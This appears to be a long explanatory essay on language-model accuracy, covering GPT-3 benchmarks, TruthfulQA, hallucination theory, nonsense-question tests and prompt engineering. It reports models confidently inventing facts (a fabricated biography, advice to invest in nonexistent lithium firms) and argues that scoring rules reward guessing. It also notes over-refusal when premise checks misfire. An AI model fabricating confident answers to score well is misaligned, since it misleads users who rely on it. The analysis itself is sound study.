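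In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) followed Turing's instructions more closely and removed the time limit. Only one participant mistook their model, GPT-4, for the person, and the researchers call claims of a pass premature. GPT-4 is older than GPT-4.5, so the extra time may not explain the whole difference. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison, using 72,191 tests of 37 AI systems on six tasks, including conversation and captioning pictures. They found that the gap between people and machines was narrowing.

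Models can now pass as people in short conversations if prompted to, which goes well beyond what GPT-3 managed with 200-word articles. None of these experiments measured whether the text was true.

### General knowledge and arithmetic

The first measurements of GPT-3's accuracy came from the same paper as the news quiz. Brown and colleagues gave the model three existing collections of factual questions. Trivia enthusiasts wrote the questions in TriviaQA. The questions in WebQuestions and Natural Questions come from what people typed into Google, and the answers to Natural Questions are in Wikipedia articles. GPT-3 had to answer from its parameters, without looking anything up.

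| | TriviaQA | WebQuestions | Natural Questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3, no examples in the prompt | 64.3% | 14.4% | 14.6% |
| GPT-3, one example | 68.0% | 25.3% | 23.0% |
| GPT-3, few-shot prompt | 71.2% | 41.5% | 29.9% |
| Best earlier model without lookup | 60.5% | 44.7% | 36.6% |

The earlier model in the last row was a version of Google's T5 trained further to answer questions. GPT-3 had no such training, so these were strong results for 2020. On TriviaQA it even beat a system that had scored 68.0% and could search 21 million documents. But GPT-3 would have given wrong answers to about 70% of questions like those in Natural Questions.

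Some questions might have been in the training text along with their answers. To check, the researchers removed every question that shared a long enough run of words with that text, and the three scores moved by no more than a tenth of a point. Memorised quiz questions therefore don't seem to explain the results, although the underlying facts must have been somewhere in the training text.

For arithmetic, the researchers generated 2,000 random problems of each type and counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right. With a few-shot prompt, GPT-3 correctly answered 100% of two-digit additions, 80.2% of three-digit ones, about 25% of four-digit ones and about 10% of five-digit ones. Its subtraction scores were similar, except that it did better on three-digit subtraction than on three-digit addition, at 94.2%. It correctly answered 29.2% of two-digit multiplications and 21.3% of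 problems with three single digits and two operations, such as 6+(4*8).

The model had not simply memorised the sums, since a search of its training text found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions. Its wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was following some version of the usual procedure and making slips. Its accuracy fell quickly as the numbers got longer. GPT-3 wrote its answers to five-digit problems in the same format as its answers to two-digit ones, so a user who had seen it add 48 and 76 correctly had no warning that the longer sums were less reliable. Kevin Lacker found a related weakness that summer when he asked it to count small groups of objects.

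### How the choice of questions moves the score

A test score is an average over the questions in the test, so GPT-3 can score very differently on tests that could all be labelled "addition". It gets about 63% when half the problems are two-digit and half are four-digit, about 93% when nine in ten are two-digit, and about 33% when nine in ten are four-digit.

Factual questions also vary in difficulty, though the differences are harder to see. A model is more likely to learn a fact that appears often in its training text. Trivia questions tend to be about well-known people and events, and they often contain several clues to the same answer. Brown and colleagues suggest that Natural Questions requires very fine-grained knowledge of Wikipedia, which may have tested the limits of what GPT-3 could store.

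Part of the difference is unrelated to knowledge. On WebQuestions, examples in the prompt raised GPT-3's score from 14.4% to 41.5% without changing its parameters, while on TriviaQA they added only seven points. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" suggests that the WebQuestions questions or the style of their answers were unfamiliar to the model. A grader that compares strings will reject a correct answer in the wrong form, and the examples show GPT-3 which form to use.

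Test designers can also choose questions by how models do on them. University of Sydney's *AI is failing humanity's last exam* (2026) describes an extreme case, a test named Humanity's Last Exam. Academics wrote expert-level questions, and the organisers tried each one on leading models and rejected any that a model could answer. When the test came out in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and OpenAI's o1 scored 8%, while chatbots were scoring above 90% on popular tests. This is a sensible way to build a test that will stay hard for a while, but the low scores follow largely from the method, so 2.7% is a very poor estimate of GPT-4o's accuracy on questions in general.

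### Questions that people get wrong

TruthfulQA contains 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. Its creators, Lin, Hilton and Evans, wanted questions with a popular wrong answer, because a program that imitates human writing may repeat it. GPT-3's answers included the claims that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck and that coughing can help stop a heart attack.

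The researchers wrote a first batch of questions, tested them on GPT-3, and dropped most of those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They used this experience to write another 380, which they did not test on the model.

With its best-performing prompt, GPT-3 gave true answers to 58% of the questions in TruthfulQA, compared with 94% for a human participant. The 58% includes replies such as "I have no comment", which counted as true. Only 21% of GPT-3's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's, and 42% were informative but false. Half of the questions were selected partly because GPT-3 had failed on them, so these figures don't measure its general accuracy and are compatible with its 71% on TriviaQA.

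Larger versions of GPT-3 did steadily better on TriviaQA, but on TruthfulQA the largest models were generally the least truthful. The filtering may have been unfair to the largest GPT-3, since the authors had used that model to choose the questions. But they found the same pattern in a separate family of models, from the research group EleutherAI, that had played no part in the filtering. The largest of these, with 6 billion parameters, was 17% less truthful than a version with 125 million.

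TruthfulQA also reports results on ordinary trivia questions, rewritten from the originals in a similar form, and larger models did better on these. Their lower scores on the original questions therefore came from being better at predicting what people write, which on those topics is often false, and not from being worse at answering questions. A small model that hasn't learned the superstition about mirrors may give a vague answer, which a judge won't mark as false.

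If this is right, making a base model bigger will correct some of its errors and strengthen others, depending on the subject. Developers who want truthful answers would then have to train for truthfulness, or at least for something closer to it than predicting the next word.

### What InstructGPT's training changed

OpenAI trained InstructGPT using written answers and rankings from about 40 contractors. Long Ouyang and colleagues described the work in March 2022 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters.

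Accuracy also improved, but by less. On TruthfulQA, InstructGPT gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. The improvement was just as large on questions that hadn't been filtered against GPT-3, so the filtering doesn't explain it. When a prompt told the models to answer "I have no comment" if they weren't certain, InstructGPT tended to decline, while GPT-3 was more likely to give a confidently worded false answer.

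The researchers also looked at tasks such as summarising, where everything in the answer should come from a text the user supplied. GPT-3 added invented information in 41% of cases and InstructGPT in 21%. InstructGPT also sometimes accepted a false premise in a question as true.

A model that small can't have stored as many facts as the original GPT-3, so people were probably judging mostly whether it did what they had asked. The results on truthfulness are easier to explain if the training changed how the model used what it had already learned. A base model can plausibly continue a question with either a popular myth or its correction, and training on enough rankings by people who prefer the correction makes the correction more probable. This works only when the model has already learned the correct answer from its training text.

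### Why models still guess

In September 2025 Adam Kalai and three colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which treats these missing facts mathematically. Hallucinating here means producing a plausible falsehood. In their opening example, they asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

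Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one person's from everyone else's. The fact has to be in its training text, preferably more than once. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" proves that, under certain assumptions, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text gives an approximate lower limit on a base model's error rate for facts of that kind. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

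A model could avoid those errors by declining to answer, and later training could in principle teach it to do so. The paper argues that the usual tests discourage this, because most of them give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule a guess can only help. In Arram Sabeti's question about the 40th president, GPT-3 assigned a probability of 5.87% to "George". A test-taker whose best answer had only a 6% chance of being right would still score higher on average by giving it than by declining. Developers who choose between versions of a model by such scores will tend to choose the ones that guess.

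Kalai and colleagues propose penalties for wrong answers, with the rule written into the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

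which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a mistake costs 3 points, and a model that is 60% sure expects to lose 0.6 points by answering. It does better to admit that it doesn't know. With a threshold of 0 the penalty disappears, which is the rule most tests already use.

OpenAI illustrated the problem with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

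| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5 Thinking Mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

A leaderboard that counts only correct answers puts o4-mini slightly ahead of GPT-5 Thinking Mini, although o4-mini was wrong almost three times as often. Under the 75% rule, o4-mini would score about −2 points per question and GPT-5 Thinking Mini about −0.6. Even GPT-5 Thinking Mini, the more cautious model, got more than half of the answers it gave wrong, so it still answered far too often for that threshold. SimpleQA uses questions that earlier OpenAI models got wrong, and the models had no web search, so ordinary users would have seen far fewer errors.

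Better scoring would not add to a model's knowledge, and the proposal depends on the model being able to estimate its own uncertainty usefully. GPT-3 was never tested this way in 2020. TriviaQA, WebQuestions and Natural Questions counted only correct answers, so GPT-3's score on Natural Questions would have been the same whether the 70% it missed were blanks or confident wrong answers.

### Easy questions, asked more than once

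By late 2026 the best models answered most easy questions correctly. Nine people averaged 83.7% on SimpleBench, a set of just over 200 trick questions that need no specialist knowledge. Anthropic's model Claude Fable scored 81.9%, and SimpleBench's claim that people outperform every model tested has since been struck out.

In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues built a test of how often such a model gets an easy question wrong when someone asks it again. They collected embarrassing failures that people had posted on social media, in areas including counting, simple arithmetic and questions with a false premise, then wrote new questions of the same kinds. Each question had to be easy for a person without expertise, and a model's failure had to look absurd. The test has 544 prompts in groups of four, with an original question and three close variants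 in each group.

The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when a model had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a group. The highest score on this measure was 92.4%, by a model that *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. All five scored 100% when one correct answer in several tries was enough.

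Chance alone would explain some of this drop. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent mistakes, gets four answers in a row right about 89% of the time. But the comparison shows that the best models could solve these problems and sometimes failed to. For weaker models, the gap between the most lenient and the strictest measure was as wide as 80 points.

Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models, all from the first half of 2026, had failed it at least once in four tries. Ordinary easy questions would therefore produce fewer errors. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, for example on questions about how many coffee mugs in a photograph had no steam rising from them, and GPT-3 could not take pictures as input. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with picture questions than with text.

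## Confident answers to nonsense questions

Several of GPT-3's best-known absurd answers of 2020 come from one blog post, *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, which Kevin Lacker published on 6 July. He wanted to know how close GPT-3 came to passing for a person, and the post includes 48 of his questions with GPT-3's answers. By a generous count, about half of the answers are fine, but this doesn't measure GPT-3's general accuracy because Lacker looked for questions it would get wrong.

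### Lacker's session

Lacker began with common sense questions. GPT-3 answered that a giraffe has two eyes and a frog has four legs, and that animals don't have three legs because they would fall over. It then got four of five weight comparisons right, including elephant versus mouse and car versus football player, but wrongly answered, "A pencil is heavier than a toaster." Lacker guessed that no web page compares the two, and decided that the way to stump GPT-3 was to ask about things nobody would ever discuss.

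Lacker then asked again how many eyes various things have. GPT-3 again said that a giraffe has two, and correctly said that a spider has eight. It also said that Lacker's foot has two eyes and that the sun and a blade of grass have one each. He then asked nonsense questions. GPT-3 answered that there are three bonks in a quoit, that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen, and that "You sporgle a morgle by using a sporgle." When Lacker asked whether it understood these questions, it answered that it did.

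GPT-3 did much better on trivia. It correctly named Thomas Jefferson as president in 1801, Toledo as the city in Ohio's northwest corner, and Lasker as the man Capablanca beat to become world chess champion. Lacker thought it was above human level on this sort of question. He then asked who was president in 1700, 1650, 1620 and 1600, before the office existed, and GPT-3 gave a name each time. When he asked who won the World Series in 2021, 2022 and 2023, which had not been played yet, it answered the New York Yankees all three times.

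Lacker's last set of questions tested logic. GPT-3 correctly gave the numbers that come before 100, 123 and 1,000. For the number before 10,000, it answered "Nine thousand and ninety-nine", and for the number before a million, "Nine hundred thousand and ninety-nine". It wrote a correct line of code for reversing a list, but when Lacker asked it to reverse a list of eight numbers, it returned all eight in the wrong order. It also lost track of objects. When asked what was left in a box that held a marble and a paper clip after someone added a pencil and removed the marble, it answered that only the paper clip was left.

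### Four kinds of failure

These answers are about equally silly to read, but they are evidence of different things.

Some of the questions use invented words or units. When asked how many bonks are in a quoit, GPT-3 answered "three". A quoit is a ring that people throw in a game, and nobody measures it in bonks, so the answer shows only that GPT-3, with this prompt, went along with the question instead of objecting. It doesn't reveal a gap in GPT-3's knowledge. Going along is also more reasonable than it seems, because "How many pecks are in a bushel?" has the same form, and a person who had never met either word couldn't tell from the sentence that it has an answer (four).

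Other questions use ordinary words but assume something impossible, such as that the sun has eyes. GPT-3 may or may not have learned the relevant fact. To find out, one could ask it directly whether the sun has eyes, or when the United States got its first president, but Lacker's post includes neither question. *RefusalBench* (2025) separates an "impossible property" (the weight of a square circle) from a "category swap" (the colour of sadness), and a model is supposed to reject both. Many people would answer "blue" to the second, so even a category mistake doesn't always call for a refusal.

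The presidents also rest on an impossible assumption, since the office dates from 1789, but these wrong answers carry a good deal of information:

| Year asked about | GPT-3's answer | Position held |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1700 | William Penn | Founder and proprietor of Pennsylvania, living there that year |
| 1650 | Richard Bennett | Governor of Virginia from 1652 |
| 1620 | James I | King of England, which had a colony in Virginia |
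| 1600 | Elizabeth I | Queen of England, which had no lasting colony in America yet |

Lacker called them "good guesses", and he was right. A program that picked famous names at random would almost never produce this list, and Bennett isn't famous. The network must have linked each date with people who held power then, mostly over some part of America. GPT-3's mistake was to answer a similar but sensible question, roughly "who was in charge?", in a sentence that states something false.

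The World Series questions were unanswerable for a different reason. In July 2020 nobody knew the results, so the answers weren't yet false, and the Yankees were the best single guess. They had won 27 of the 115 World Series played by then, more than twice as many as any other team. But a team with that record would still fail to win about three times in four, and GPT-3 expressed no uncertainty when it wrote "The New York Yankees won the World Series in 2021." That would have been just as much of a failure if the Yankees had gone on to win.

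The clearest errors are in counting back from 10,000, reversing the list, emptying the box, and comparing the pencil and the toaster. These are sensible questions with one right answer, so a refusal would have been no better than a mistake. The wrong answer for 10,000 may have come from the answer before it. GPT-3 had just written "Nine hundred and ninety-nine" for 1,000, and "Nine thousand and ninety-nine" is the same phrase with one word changed. A single run of each question can't show how often GPT-3 would make such mistakes. The 2,000-problem arithmetic tests that Brown and colleagues ran are much better evidence of that.

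### How the sun got an eye

Lacker's question about the sun came after OpenAI's default prompt, in which every question gets a direct answer. The most likely continuation was therefore another direct answer, beginning "The sun has".

Once the software had added those words, the sentence needed a quantity, and "I don't know" was no longer a natural continuation. The network gave "one" enough probability for the software to pick it, "eye" followed, and the finished sentence became part of the document. When Lacker next asked about a blade of grass, the text that GPT-3 was continuing already said that the sun has one eye.

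Lacker printed the prompt, and the network only assigns probabilities to the next token. GPT-3 gave a sensible reply when Lacker followed the question about its favourite animal with just "Why?", so earlier exchanges must have stayed in the text, at least for a while. But Lacker did not record the probabilities or the temperature, so nobody can tell whether "one" was by far the most likely token or a fluke.

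The prompt also can't be the whole explanation. Its lack of refusals explains why GPT-3 didn't reject the question, but not why it answered that the sun has one eye instead of none. "The sun has no eyes" would have been true, direct, and in exactly the same form as the examples in the prompt. GPT-3 could also give negative answers, since it had earlier answered Lacker that there are no animals with three legs.

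There are two plausible guesses about why GPT-3 said the sun has one eye. People rarely write down a "how many" question when the answer is none, so in the training text a positive number nearly always follows. The document also already contained the sentence "Your foot has two eyes," which may have made a similar answer about the sun more likely. An early user could have tested the second guess by changing that line to "Your foot has no eyes" and asking about the sun again.

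*GPT-3: Don't Know Much About Geography* records a longer series of such answers from a later session. The geographer Alexander Brenning asked whether lithium mining was an important industry in Jena, a German city that has none, and GPT-3 said it was. When he asked whether he should invest in lithium companies based there, it replied, "Yes, you should." He then asked for his own date of birth and got 18 February 1887. In response to further questions, GPT-3 said that this Alexander Brenning was born in St Petersburg, was the son of a colonel, had a law degree, and was the subject of a biography by someone named A.A. Kuznetsov. When Brenning repeated the questions in German, GPT-3 described a writer born in Berlin five days after the man in the English answers.

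Each new detail fits the ones before it, as the explanation predicts. The two birthplaces also suggest that GPT-3 was making the man up as it went along rather than recalling somebody. But the evidence about lithium is weaker than it looks, because Brenning mentioned lithium companies in Jena in the second question. GPT-3 might have recommended them even without the first answer in the text.

Brenning's session also suggests that Lacker's prompt was not solely to blame. By then, OpenAI's question-and-answer mode was supposed to reply "Unknown" when it had no answer, which Brenning would have accepted, but it answered with the colonel's son.

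### How the lines travelled

Lacker's post gives readers most of what they need to judge the answers. It includes the prompt, GPT-3's successes and failures, his warning about the effect of the prompt, and links to other users' prompts that helped GPT-3 handle nonsense better. People who shared the answers left out most of this context.

Tech Brew's newsletter of 20 July quoted two answers, the heavy pencil and the three bonks, as the reasons GPT-3 had failed Lacker's Turing test. It summarised all the correct answers as "impressive answers" and mentioned neither the prompt nor the warning. It also left out that the pencil was the only miss in five weight comparisons, so a reader would probably assume that GPT-3 was very bad at them. Like the demonstrations that made GPT-3 look good, the newsletter cherry-picked its examples, but it chose failures.

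Mind Matters' blog post *GPT-3 Is “Mindblowing” If You Don't Question It Too Closely* kept more of Lacker's material. It reproduced all four answers about presidents, with his remark about good guesses, and three of the five counting answers, including one that was correct. It left out the default prompt and the trivia questions GPT-3 answered correctly, and mistakenly credited the lines to a different post of Lacker's, "Conversation with GPT-3". It also described the presidents as random well-known figures of the era, directly below the passage in which Lacker explains why they weren't random.

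On one discussion forum, a reader copied out all five answers about eyes, including the correct ones for the giraffe and the spider. The reader also copied Lacker's advice that judges in a Turing test should ask some nonsense questions. Someone replied with a joke about feet with eyes, then admired the answers about presidents because the mistakes made sense. The forum thread, the least formal of these sources, preserved the mixture of right and wrong answers better than the newsletter did.

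A directory of GPT-3 products summarized Lacker's post *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* in one sentence, saying that GPT-3 did well on simple factual questions, such as who was president in 1955, but also "happily answered absurd questions." The 1955 example is wrong. That question appears in the post only in the default prompt, where a person wrote the answer.

Nobody seems to have studied why people repeated these lines, so any explanation is conjecture. Their brevity must have helped. "There are three bonks in a quoit" is seven words long and can be quoted without an introduction, whereas the example of the marble in the box takes a paragraph to present. The lines are also funny, mostly because GPT-3's tone is the same as when it gives facts about Jefferson.

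Nonsense answers may have spread mainly because anyone can see the error. In a 2020 article that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, the writer looked at a popular demonstration in which GPT-3 filled in a spreadsheet about American states. It gave Michigan a population of 10.3 million, which the state has never had, and made Alaska a state in 1906 instead of 1959. Those mistakes could do more harm than saying that the sun has an eye, because somebody might use the spreadsheet. But readers have to look them up to notice them, and they aren't very funny. If this is right, the answers that spread most easily correctly showed people that GPT-3 made mistakes but misled them about what those mistakes usually looked like.

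### Nonsense questions in 2025 and 2026

Questions as blunt as Lacker's no longer separate good models from bad, so researchers have had to write subtler ones. *MultiHoax* (2025) notes that recent models easily handle older, simpler false-premise questions, and it introduces a set that takes several steps of reasoning to see through.

The best-known collection of nonsense questions is BullshitBench, by Peter Gostev. Its second version has 100 questions about software, finance, law, medicine and physics. Each uses real terms in a professional-looking sentence that means nothing. One asks about the "fiduciary intensity" of the parts of a board resolution. Three AI models grade every response as clear pushback, partial recognition or accepted nonsense.

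Arena, a company that compares AI models, reports that rates of clear pushback ranged from 2% to 91% across 88 combinations of model and settings. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, and Claude models took the first eleven places. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 reached 78%. The best OpenAI and Google models at the time, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, both scored 48%. Anthropic's improvement was recent, since Claude Opus 4.1 had scored only 43%. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every company accepted nonsense prompts at least half the time until late 2025.

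A low score here doesn't mean that a model accepted all the other questions as valid. Gostev's May 2026 notes on *BullshitBench v2* give the full split for the chat version of GPT-5.5: 34 cases of clear pushback, 39 of partial recognition and 27 of accepted nonsense. The model treated about a quarter of the questions as valid, which is bad, but much better than a score of 34% suggests.

Model size explains only part of the variation in scores. DeepSeek V3.2, with 685 billion parameters, scored 13%, far behind the smaller Qwen 3.5. Letting a model reason before answering often lowered its score. Arena suggests that reasoning training teaches models to solve whatever problem they get, so they spend the extra effort building an answer rather than checking whether the question makes sense.

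*BullshitBench v2: A Methodology Critique* offers another explanation. The grading instructions give no credit to a response that spots the nonsense and then helps anyway, and reasoning tended to make responses from non-Anthropic models longer and more helpful. Gemini 3 Pro rejected one legal question when it answered without reasoning, but with reasoning it called the same question "a magnificent question" and worked out an answer, which all three graders scored zero. About 6% of the responses graded as accepting nonsense explicitly say that something is wrong with the question.

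So the test measures whether a model objects clearly to a nonsense question, and underestimates how often it notices one. The clear objection matters more to a user. Someone who asks about an invented medical concept and gets a treatment plan with a brief remark about unusual terminology is not much better off than someone who gets only the plan. The critique accepts that scoring what the user sees is defensible. 6% is also too little to close a gap of more than forty points between companies.

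People also ask questions with false premises by accident. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested five models on 1,000 real questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Half of the questions assumed something untrue, and the models answered these just as fluently as the rest. Asking the models directly whether a question was sound helped only a little. Four of them scored between 0.64 and 0.67 at telling the two kinds apart, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The fifth, a small model, approved nearly every question and scored below chance.

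Small models that run on the user's own device can still handle questions with false premises very poorly. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) gave one such model, already in use, 110 of these questions, including some about things that don't exist. It made up answers to 69.1% of them, compared with 26.4% for Google's Gemma and 12.7% for Meta's Llama, which are comparable small models. The on-device model wrongly declined only one of 150 ordinary questions.

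*Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that a model gets worse at answering questions in general when it checks their premises unreliably. Most questions are sensible, so even a small rate of false alarms spoils many good answers. If 5% of questions have a false premise, and a checker flags 65% of those but also 35% of the sound ones, it will raise about ten wrong objections for every right one.

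Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, examined models' internal activity to find out why they answer impossible questions. They used mathematics and programming questions that break a formal rule, such as a request for the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined. Models often returned a value anyway. The researchers compared activity on these questions with activity on similar answerable ones, before the model began its answer, and found a single pattern that separated the two. Given one question of each kind, a score based on this pattern would pick out the impossible one about 94% of the time, averaged over 11 models.

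This pattern had almost nothing in common with the one that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Du and Hu argue that the models detect the impossibility, but that detecting it is not strongly linked to declining to answer. Artificially strengthening or weakening the pattern changed how often several of the models acknowledged the problem, while random changes of the same size had little effect. That supports their account, although they relied on AI-assisted labels to identify acknowledgements. They also restrict their main result to formal impossibilities, which do not include a question about a president in 1700.

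The two patterns were already separate in base models, before any training to follow instructions. GPT-3 was also a base model, so it may have carried some signal that a question about the sun's eyes was odd and still continued with "one". Lacker's transcript can't show whether it did, because that would require access to the network's internal activity, and OpenAI's API returned only text and word probabilities.

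## Whether a better prompt shows hidden ability

Early users of GPT-3 could change the prompt but couldn't look inside the network. After Kevin Lacker published his exchanges, some of them changed the prompt and got GPT-3 to reject the kind of nonsense question it had answered for him. They concluded that his examples showed a weakness in the prompt rather than the model.

### The argument that failures prove little

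Their argument has three premises:

- If any prompt gets GPT-3 to do a task correctly, GPT-3 is able to do it.
- If GPT-3 fails with one prompt, it may still succeed with another, so the failure doesn't show that it lacks the ability.
- People who publish failures have usually tried only one prompt, or a few.

It follows that published failures say little about what GPT-3 can do.

Gwern Branwen (2020) tweeted on 17 July that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." The line echoes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who said that testing can show the presence of bugs in a program but never their absence. Branwen added that when GPT-3 seemed to fail, a different prompt or different settings nearly always worked in the end, so "the failure was mine". Arram Sabeti took the same view in *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality*, writing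 that a failure "only proves that your prompt didn't work".

Nick Cammarata, who worked at OpenAI, said in a reply to Lacker's post that GPT-3 is "not trying to be right". Sabeti quotes the reply in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*. GPT-3 continues the text with whatever the AI in that text would probably write. The user therefore has to establish in the prompt what that AI can and can't do, and Lacker's prompt portrayed one that answers everything.

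Branwen also compared GPT-3 with a child taking an IQ test. A child is unlikely to get a top score by accident but can easily get a bad one by being bored, frightened or unfamiliar with the language. A psychologist has to rule these out before taking a low score seriously. Branwen wanted GPT-3's critics to do the same by trying several prompts, checking the settings and looking at where the answers went wrong.

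Good evidence for this view came from tasks that had nothing to do with nonsense. GPT-3 did much better at arithmetic when users put commas in the numbers, because the commas changed how the software split the digits into tokens. Brown and colleagues had found GPT-3 no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, but a better prompt later got it above 70%. Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell found in 2021 that GPT-3 translated French better from a bare "French:" and "English:" format than from the ten worked examples in OpenAI's own test. A blogger could underestimate the model by choosing a poor prompt, as the people who built it had.

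A successful prompt does not always show that the model had a hidden ability. The prompt may contain the answer, so a fair test must leave out whatever the model is supposed to know. The success may also be luck. If a model guesses at random on a yes-or-no question, someone who tries five prompts has a 97% chance of getting at least one right answer. A success is therefore convincing only if the same prompt works on many questions.

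Failing with one prompt doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability, but it is evidence. Suppose a model that has the ability shows it with half of all sensible prompts. Each failure with a new prompt is then twice as likely if the model lacks the ability as if it has it. Ten failures are about 1,000 times as likely, if the prompts differ enough to count as independent.

Branwen drew a negative conclusion about GPT-3's ability to tell whether a string of 0s and 1s contained an odd or an even number of 1s. However many examples Branwen added to the prompt, GPT-3 gave the two possible answers almost exactly equal probabilities. This is much more informative than a wrong answer, because it shows that the network had no tendency toward the right one.

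### Cammarata's prompt and Sabeti's test

Cammarata put a short introduction in front of Lacker's prompt. It described a conversation between a human and "a brilliant AI" that answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense. He also added two nonsense questions, each followed by that reply. Branwen called prompts of this kind "uncertainty prompts", which allow the model to reject a question or say it doesn't know.

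When Sabeti used this prompt to ask how many bonks are in a quoit, GPT-3 wrote "yo be real", the reply described earlier, whose first word had a probability of only about 36%. Sabeti then typed in the second most likely first word, "A", and GPT-3 completed the sentence as "A quoit has two bonks."

Cammarata said he hadn't tried many prompts and might have been lucky, so Sabeti tested the idea on dozens of questions. He wrote a longer prompt with the same introduction and 13 worked examples, five of which used nonsense questions. He then checked whether GPT-3 treated each new question as sensible or nonsense, regardless of the answer's accuracy.

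| Kind of question | Example | Sorted correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common and factual | What is the capital of California? | 10 of 10 |
| Less common or more complicated | Why do humans need to sleep? | 8 of 10 |
| About something physically impossible | Can I walk to Mars? | 6 of 6 |
| Sensible but unknowable | What have I got in my pocket? | 5 of 10 |
| Random letters and digits | i43iiu3098w09fwjij4? | 2 of 2 |
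| Invented words | Who farpaored the galamoord? | 2 of 2 |
| Real words in a meaningless order | Can you sneeze carpet jingle? | 5 of 5 |
| Category errors | How much does red weigh? | 5 of 6 |

GPT-3 accepted 29 of the 36 sensible questions and rejected 14 of the 15 nonsense ones. Tossing a coin for each question would reject at least 14 of the 15 nonsense ones about once in 2,000 attempts, so this wasn't luck. The only nonsense question it answered was how to calculate the volume of a square, and Sabeti notes that people make that mistake too.

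Nine of the 15 nonsense questions were gibberish, which a crude filter for odd strings of words might catch. The category errors are better evidence of hidden ability. GPT-3 rejected "How many eyes does a foot have?" and "How many kidneys does a pencil have?", but correctly gave the number of eyes on a chicken and a spider and the number of kidneys in a cow. These questions have the same form, so GPT-3 must have used something it had learned about feet and chickens to tell them apart. With Lacker's prompt, it had answered that his foot has two eyes, so on this point at least, his prompt failed to bring out information that the network contained.

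The uncertainty prompt also hid information. When Sabeti asked, "How does a computer hard drive work?", GPT-3 answered "yo be real", and the rejection was about twice as probable as the next option. But when he typed "A" to force an answer, it correctly wrote that a hard drive stores data using a magnetic field. Sabeti then noticed that both examples in his prompt that started with "How" were nonsense. After he added two sensible ones, about changing a tyre and how a radio works, GPT-3 answered the hard drive question, and "yo" was no longer among the ten most probable first words. Sabeti's total of 29 counts this question as a success.

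Next, Sabeti rewrote some of the prompt's nonsense examples as eight sensible questions. GPT-3 accepted only two, about the square root of 16 and how to learn the piano. It rejected one about how to spackle a wall, three about rainbows in Hawaii, and two about where to learn the piano. Sabeti excluded these eight from his totals, along with five questions about animals and shapes that he used to check the category errors. With all 13 included, GPT-3 accepted 36 of 49 sensible questions, or 73%, compared with the 81% implied by his total.

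GPT-3 also gave wrong answers to some of the questions it accepted. It got four of the six questions about physically impossible things wrong, saying that a person can ride a mouse, dance in a thimble and walk to Mars, and that a bulldozer can fit inside a breadbox. When asked who would win the World Series in 2055, it again named the Yankees.

The unknowable questions are harder to score. GPT-3 replied "yo be real" when asked for the Gmail password of Google's co-founder Larry Page, and when asked what Cleopatra had for breakfast on the day she met Julius Caesar. Sabeti counted these replies as errors because the questions make sense, but a refusal is better for the user than an invented answer. The prompt gave GPT-3 only one way to decline, with no separate reply for questions it couldn't answer. Sabeti suggested testing whether a prompt could teach it to distinguish those questions from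 nonsense.

### The same argument in 2022

Ernest Davis ran a test of that kind two years later, after the argument had started again. In June 2022 *The Economist* published an article by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. He and his colleague David Bender had asked GPT-3 absurd questions, including when Egypt had been transported across the Golden Gate Bridge, how many pieces of sound there are in a typical cumulonimbus cloud, and what the world record was for walking across the English Channel. GPT-3 gave straight answers, in which they saw a "mind-boggling hollowness hidden just beneath its flashy surface".

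Hofstadter was less sure of himself a year later. In *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he expresses surprise that deep thinking could come from a network whose signals travel in only one direction, and says his surprise "just shows that I'm naive".

A user named rictic replied to the article on LessWrong, an online forum with many readers interested in AI. The reply used a one-sentence version of Cammarata's idea, with no worked examples. The prompt told GPT-3 to answer "yo be real" to nonsense, and to answer a question properly if it was about "something that actually happened". rictic tossed a coin before each question to decide whether to ask a real or a nonsense one, and published the complete output of the first and only attempt. GPT-3 distinguished Hofstadter and Bender's questions from the sensible ones. The software developer Simon Willison shared the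 prompt as practical advice in *GPT-3 prompt for spotting nonsense questions*.

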